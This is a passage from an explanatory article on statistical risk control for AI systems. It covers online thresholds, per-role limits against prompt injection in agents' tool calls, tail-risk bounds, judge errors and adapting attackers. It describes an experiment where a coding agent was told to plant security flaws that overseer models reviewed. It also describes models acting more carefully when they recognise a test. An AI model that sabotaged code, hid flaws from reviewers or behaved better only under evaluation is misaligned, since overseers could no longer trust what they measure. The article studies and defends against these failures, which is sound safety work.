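where λ₀ is the starting value and η is the step size. With λ̄ = 3, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.3, the excess over α is at most 3.7 percentage points after 300 steps and 0.1 after 11,000. This holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary picks. It also tolerates imperfect feedback, since errors of at most σ in the reported losses add at most σ to the bound.

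In one experiment on 300 real software problems, researchers secretly told a coding agent to plant a security flaw in its most thorough solution about half the time. Ten smaller models then reviewed each solution. With a 10% limit, the system accepted a flawed solution for 9.7% of problems and solved 15.3% of them. Always choosing the most minimal solution, which was never flawed, solved 12.0%. Always choosing the most thorough solution solved 29.0%, but 55.0% of those solutions were flawed.

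A random mix of these two extremes with the same share of flawed solutions would have solved about 15.0% of the problems. Across the six limits tested, the method solved only one to four more of the 300 problems than such a mix. Its results therefore seem to have come mostly from feedback, with little contribution from the overseers. That feedback was unrealistically good because the experimenters knew which solutions contained a planted flaw, whereas a real developer might learn of a flaw months later or never.

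A long-run average also permits several failures in a row if enough harmless steps come before or after them. Overman and Bayati say their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement monitoring of individual actions.

### Separate limits for separate groups

A system can stay within an overall budget and still fail often for one group of users or requests, as happened with the target fields (recipients and bank accounts) in agents' tool calls. Calibrating each group separately addresses this. Rahman and colleagues score how much more a field's value resembles untrusted text, such as a web page, than the user's request, and they set a separate threshold on that score for each role a field can have. If a field's score exceeds its threshold, the system restores a trusted value where one exists, and otherwise blocks the call or asks a person.

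Without any defence, 39.7% of attacks succeeded and the agents completed 35.1% of their tasks. With a threshold for each role, no attack succeeded, but the system changed or blocked 30.6% of harmless fields. The estimated share of tasks completed fell to 25.2% when the system restored trusted values and to 9.9% when it blocked the calls. Both completion figures are estimates because the researchers replayed recorded calls and didn't let the agents try again.

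Most of the protection came from giving each role its own threshold. The researchers froze the thresholds and tested them under eight new combinations of attacks and models, with a 2% budget for target fields. A single CRC threshold stayed within the budget in 57.5% of cases on average. Separate thresholds always stayed within it, with or without CRC's safety margin. When the researchers recalibrated on data from the new conditions, the margin raised compliance from 89.4% to 97.5%.

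Separate limits require enough data for every group. The table shows what happens when a developer draws 1,000 calibration cases at random and uses CRC with a loss of 0 or 1.

| Group's share of cases | Cases in the group | Smallest possible budget | Total cases needed for a 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0.2% | 198 |
| 12% | 120 | 0.8% | 825 |
| 2% | 20 | 4.8% | 4,950 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 16.7% | 19,800 |

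The developer can reduce these totals by collecting extra cases from the rare groups, if such cases exist, because each group's guarantee depends only on cases from that group. In Rahman and colleagues' data, target fields were common enough to support budgets below 1%, with 145 to 531 calibration fields per model. But all six models together produced only about 91 fields for passwords and other credentials. Even with no errors, that many fields would support a limit of about 3% at 95% confidence, and a 1% limit would need about 300 fields.

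Even a limit for one role averages over attacked and unattacked fields. The violation rate for a role equals the share of its fields under attack times the share of those attacks that succeed. In the tests, roughly 85% to 94% of target fields were under attack, so the violation rate was close to the attack success rate. In ordinary use, perhaps 1% of fields would be under attack, and a 1% budget would then hold even if every attack succeeded. To avoid this, a developer can calibrate on attacked fields alone. The limit then applies to the success rate of attacks like those in the calibration data, however common they are.

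### Rare but severe harm

Two systems with the same average loss can pose very different dangers. In this example, losses run from 0 to 1.

| System | Average loss | 90th percentile | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reply has a loss of 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One reply in 20 has a loss of 1, the rest 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 |

An ordinary CRC budget cannot distinguish the two systems. A limit on the 90th percentile would even make the second look better, because its harmful replies all lie beyond that point. The last column, conditional value at risk (CVaR), distinguishes them correctly. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to limit it.

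The method starts with several replies to each calibration prompt. A program scores each reply for harm, and people rate the replies too. For a given threshold λ, the system keeps the replies that the program scores below λ, and the loss is the worst human rating among them. Raising λ can only add replies, so it never lowers the loss. The developer starts with a strict threshold and loosens it while an upper confidence bound on the CVaR stays within the budget. In use, the system draws replies until one scores below the threshold. The guarantee covers that reply because the limit applies even to the worst reply in the set.

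The confidence bound is the CVaR in the calibration data plus a margin from the normal distribution. Its guarantee holds only in the limit of many cases, although the paper describes it as finite-sample. Two stricter versions do hold for finite samples, but they are more conservative. With 6,000 calibration prompts and 95% confidence, one of them assumes the worst possible rating for the top 1.8% of cases. If ratings run from 0 to 1, this makes the bound for the worst 10% at least about 0.18, however mild the replies are.

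Chen and colleagues tested all three versions on toxic language from Llama 2 7B, with budgets from 0.15 to 0.35. All three kept the CVaR within its limit, and the main version needed the fewest draws per reply. But the "human" ratings came from an existing toxicity classifier, and the program was a deliberately biased copy of that classifier. The experiment therefore tests the statistics but not how well the method works with real people's judgments.

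Setting a limit on tail risk requires plenty of data from the tail. With 500 cases, the worst 1% is five, so one unusual reply can change the result a great deal. Rarer harms may not appear in the data at all. If none of 5,000 replies is catastrophic, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.06%, which would still allow about 600 catastrophic replies per million. Statistical calibration can do little more at that point, and the developer has to prevent the harm another way, for example by not giving the system the ability to cause it.

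### When the judge is wrong

Every guarantee so far limits the loss as somebody has scored it. Suppose the judge, whether a person or a model, misses a share m of real violations and never raises a false alarm. If a fraction r of the delivered replies break the policy, the labels show only (1 − m) × r. Keeping the labelled rate at α therefore allows a true rate of

r = α / (1 − m).

As an illustration, with a 5% budget, a judge that misses 20% of violations would allow a true violation rate of 6.25%, and one that misses half would allow 10%. False alarms have the opposite effect. If the judge misses 20% of violations but also flags 2% of acceptable replies, a labelled rate of 5% implies a true rate of only 3.8%, and the filter is stricter than it needs to be.

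The relevant miss rate is the judge's rate among violations that get through the filter, which can be much higher than its usual rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 draft replies break the policy and the judge misses 20 of them. The filter uses a similar model, so it stops 72 of the 80 violations that the judge would catch and none of the 20 that the judge misses. Users receive 28 violations, and the judge misses 20 of these, or 71%, compared with 20% among all the drafts. Because the judge counts only eight, the CRC formula gives (8 + 1)/1,001, or 0.9%, and the threshold passes with a 1% budget although the true rate is 2.8%.

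People can again correct for this by checking a random sample of the delivered replies that the judge labelled safe. If they find no violations in 300 of them, they can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the replies labelled safe contain violations, and the developer can add one percentage point to the stated risk.

Another option is to calibrate on human ratings from the start and use the program only to rank replies, as Chen and colleagues propose. The guarantee then holds even if the program is badly wrong. A poor ranking only makes the system draw more replies before it finds one it can send. However, human ratings cost more, and raters make mistakes too.

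### When people adapt to the system

Exchangeability also fails once people change their behavior in response to the threshold. Suppose a filter fails on 2% of requests during calibration. If the people who find these requests send them five times as often, while the filter, the model and all other requests stay the same, the failure rate rises to 10/108, or 9.3%. Users with no bad intentions also adapt, some by rewording refused requests and others by asking harder questions as they come to trust the system.

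Rahman and colleagues measured what happens when attackers change their behaviour. A threshold set on the original attacks, with a 2% budget for target fields, let through violations in 4.8% of those fields on average and 60% in the worst case. After recalibration on the new attacks, a method with a separate threshold for each role brought the average down to 0.04%. Recalibration alone may not explain this improvement, because the first method used the same threshold for every role. The detector was also so weak against the new attacks that the recalibrated system changed or blocked 84% of harmless fields. A better detector reduced this to 64%.

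Recalibration restores the guarantee for attacks like those in the new data, but attackers can then change their behaviour again. Online updates can handle this in principle, because their long-run bound holds even against an adversary. But they depend on somebody noticing each failure, and people who misuse a system have a strong incentive to hide their success. A developer can also add hired testers' attempts to the calibration data, but the result then depends on how closely those testers resemble real attackers.

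### When a model recognises a test

A model's behaviour can also differ between calibration and use if the model can recognise a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests of that model, has a section on models that reason about how they will be graded or rewarded. A September revision says that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. It advises readers to weigh the lack of observed failures against findings on evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model knows it is being tested.

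The card's warning is about safety testing, so applying it to the calibration of risk thresholds is an inference. If a model recognises some calibration prompts as tests and answers them more carefully, its losses on the calibration set no longer come from the same distribution as its losses in use. Suppose that, at a given threshold, a model breaks the policy on 8% of ordinary requests but on only 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half the calibration prompts, the measured rate will be about 5%, and the developer will accept a threshold with a true rate of 8%. A larger calibration set would make the 5% estimate more precise but would not correct the error. If a model were instead more cautious with real users than in tests, the measured rate would be too high.

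Calibrating on records of real use would avoid most of this problem. The developer would collect requests that users sent and the model's replies, then have people score them. A new model has no such records, so the developer could first release it to a small share of users, with a strict threshold, and compare its violation rate there with the rate in testing. A clear difference would be a reason to discard the test data and calibrate again.
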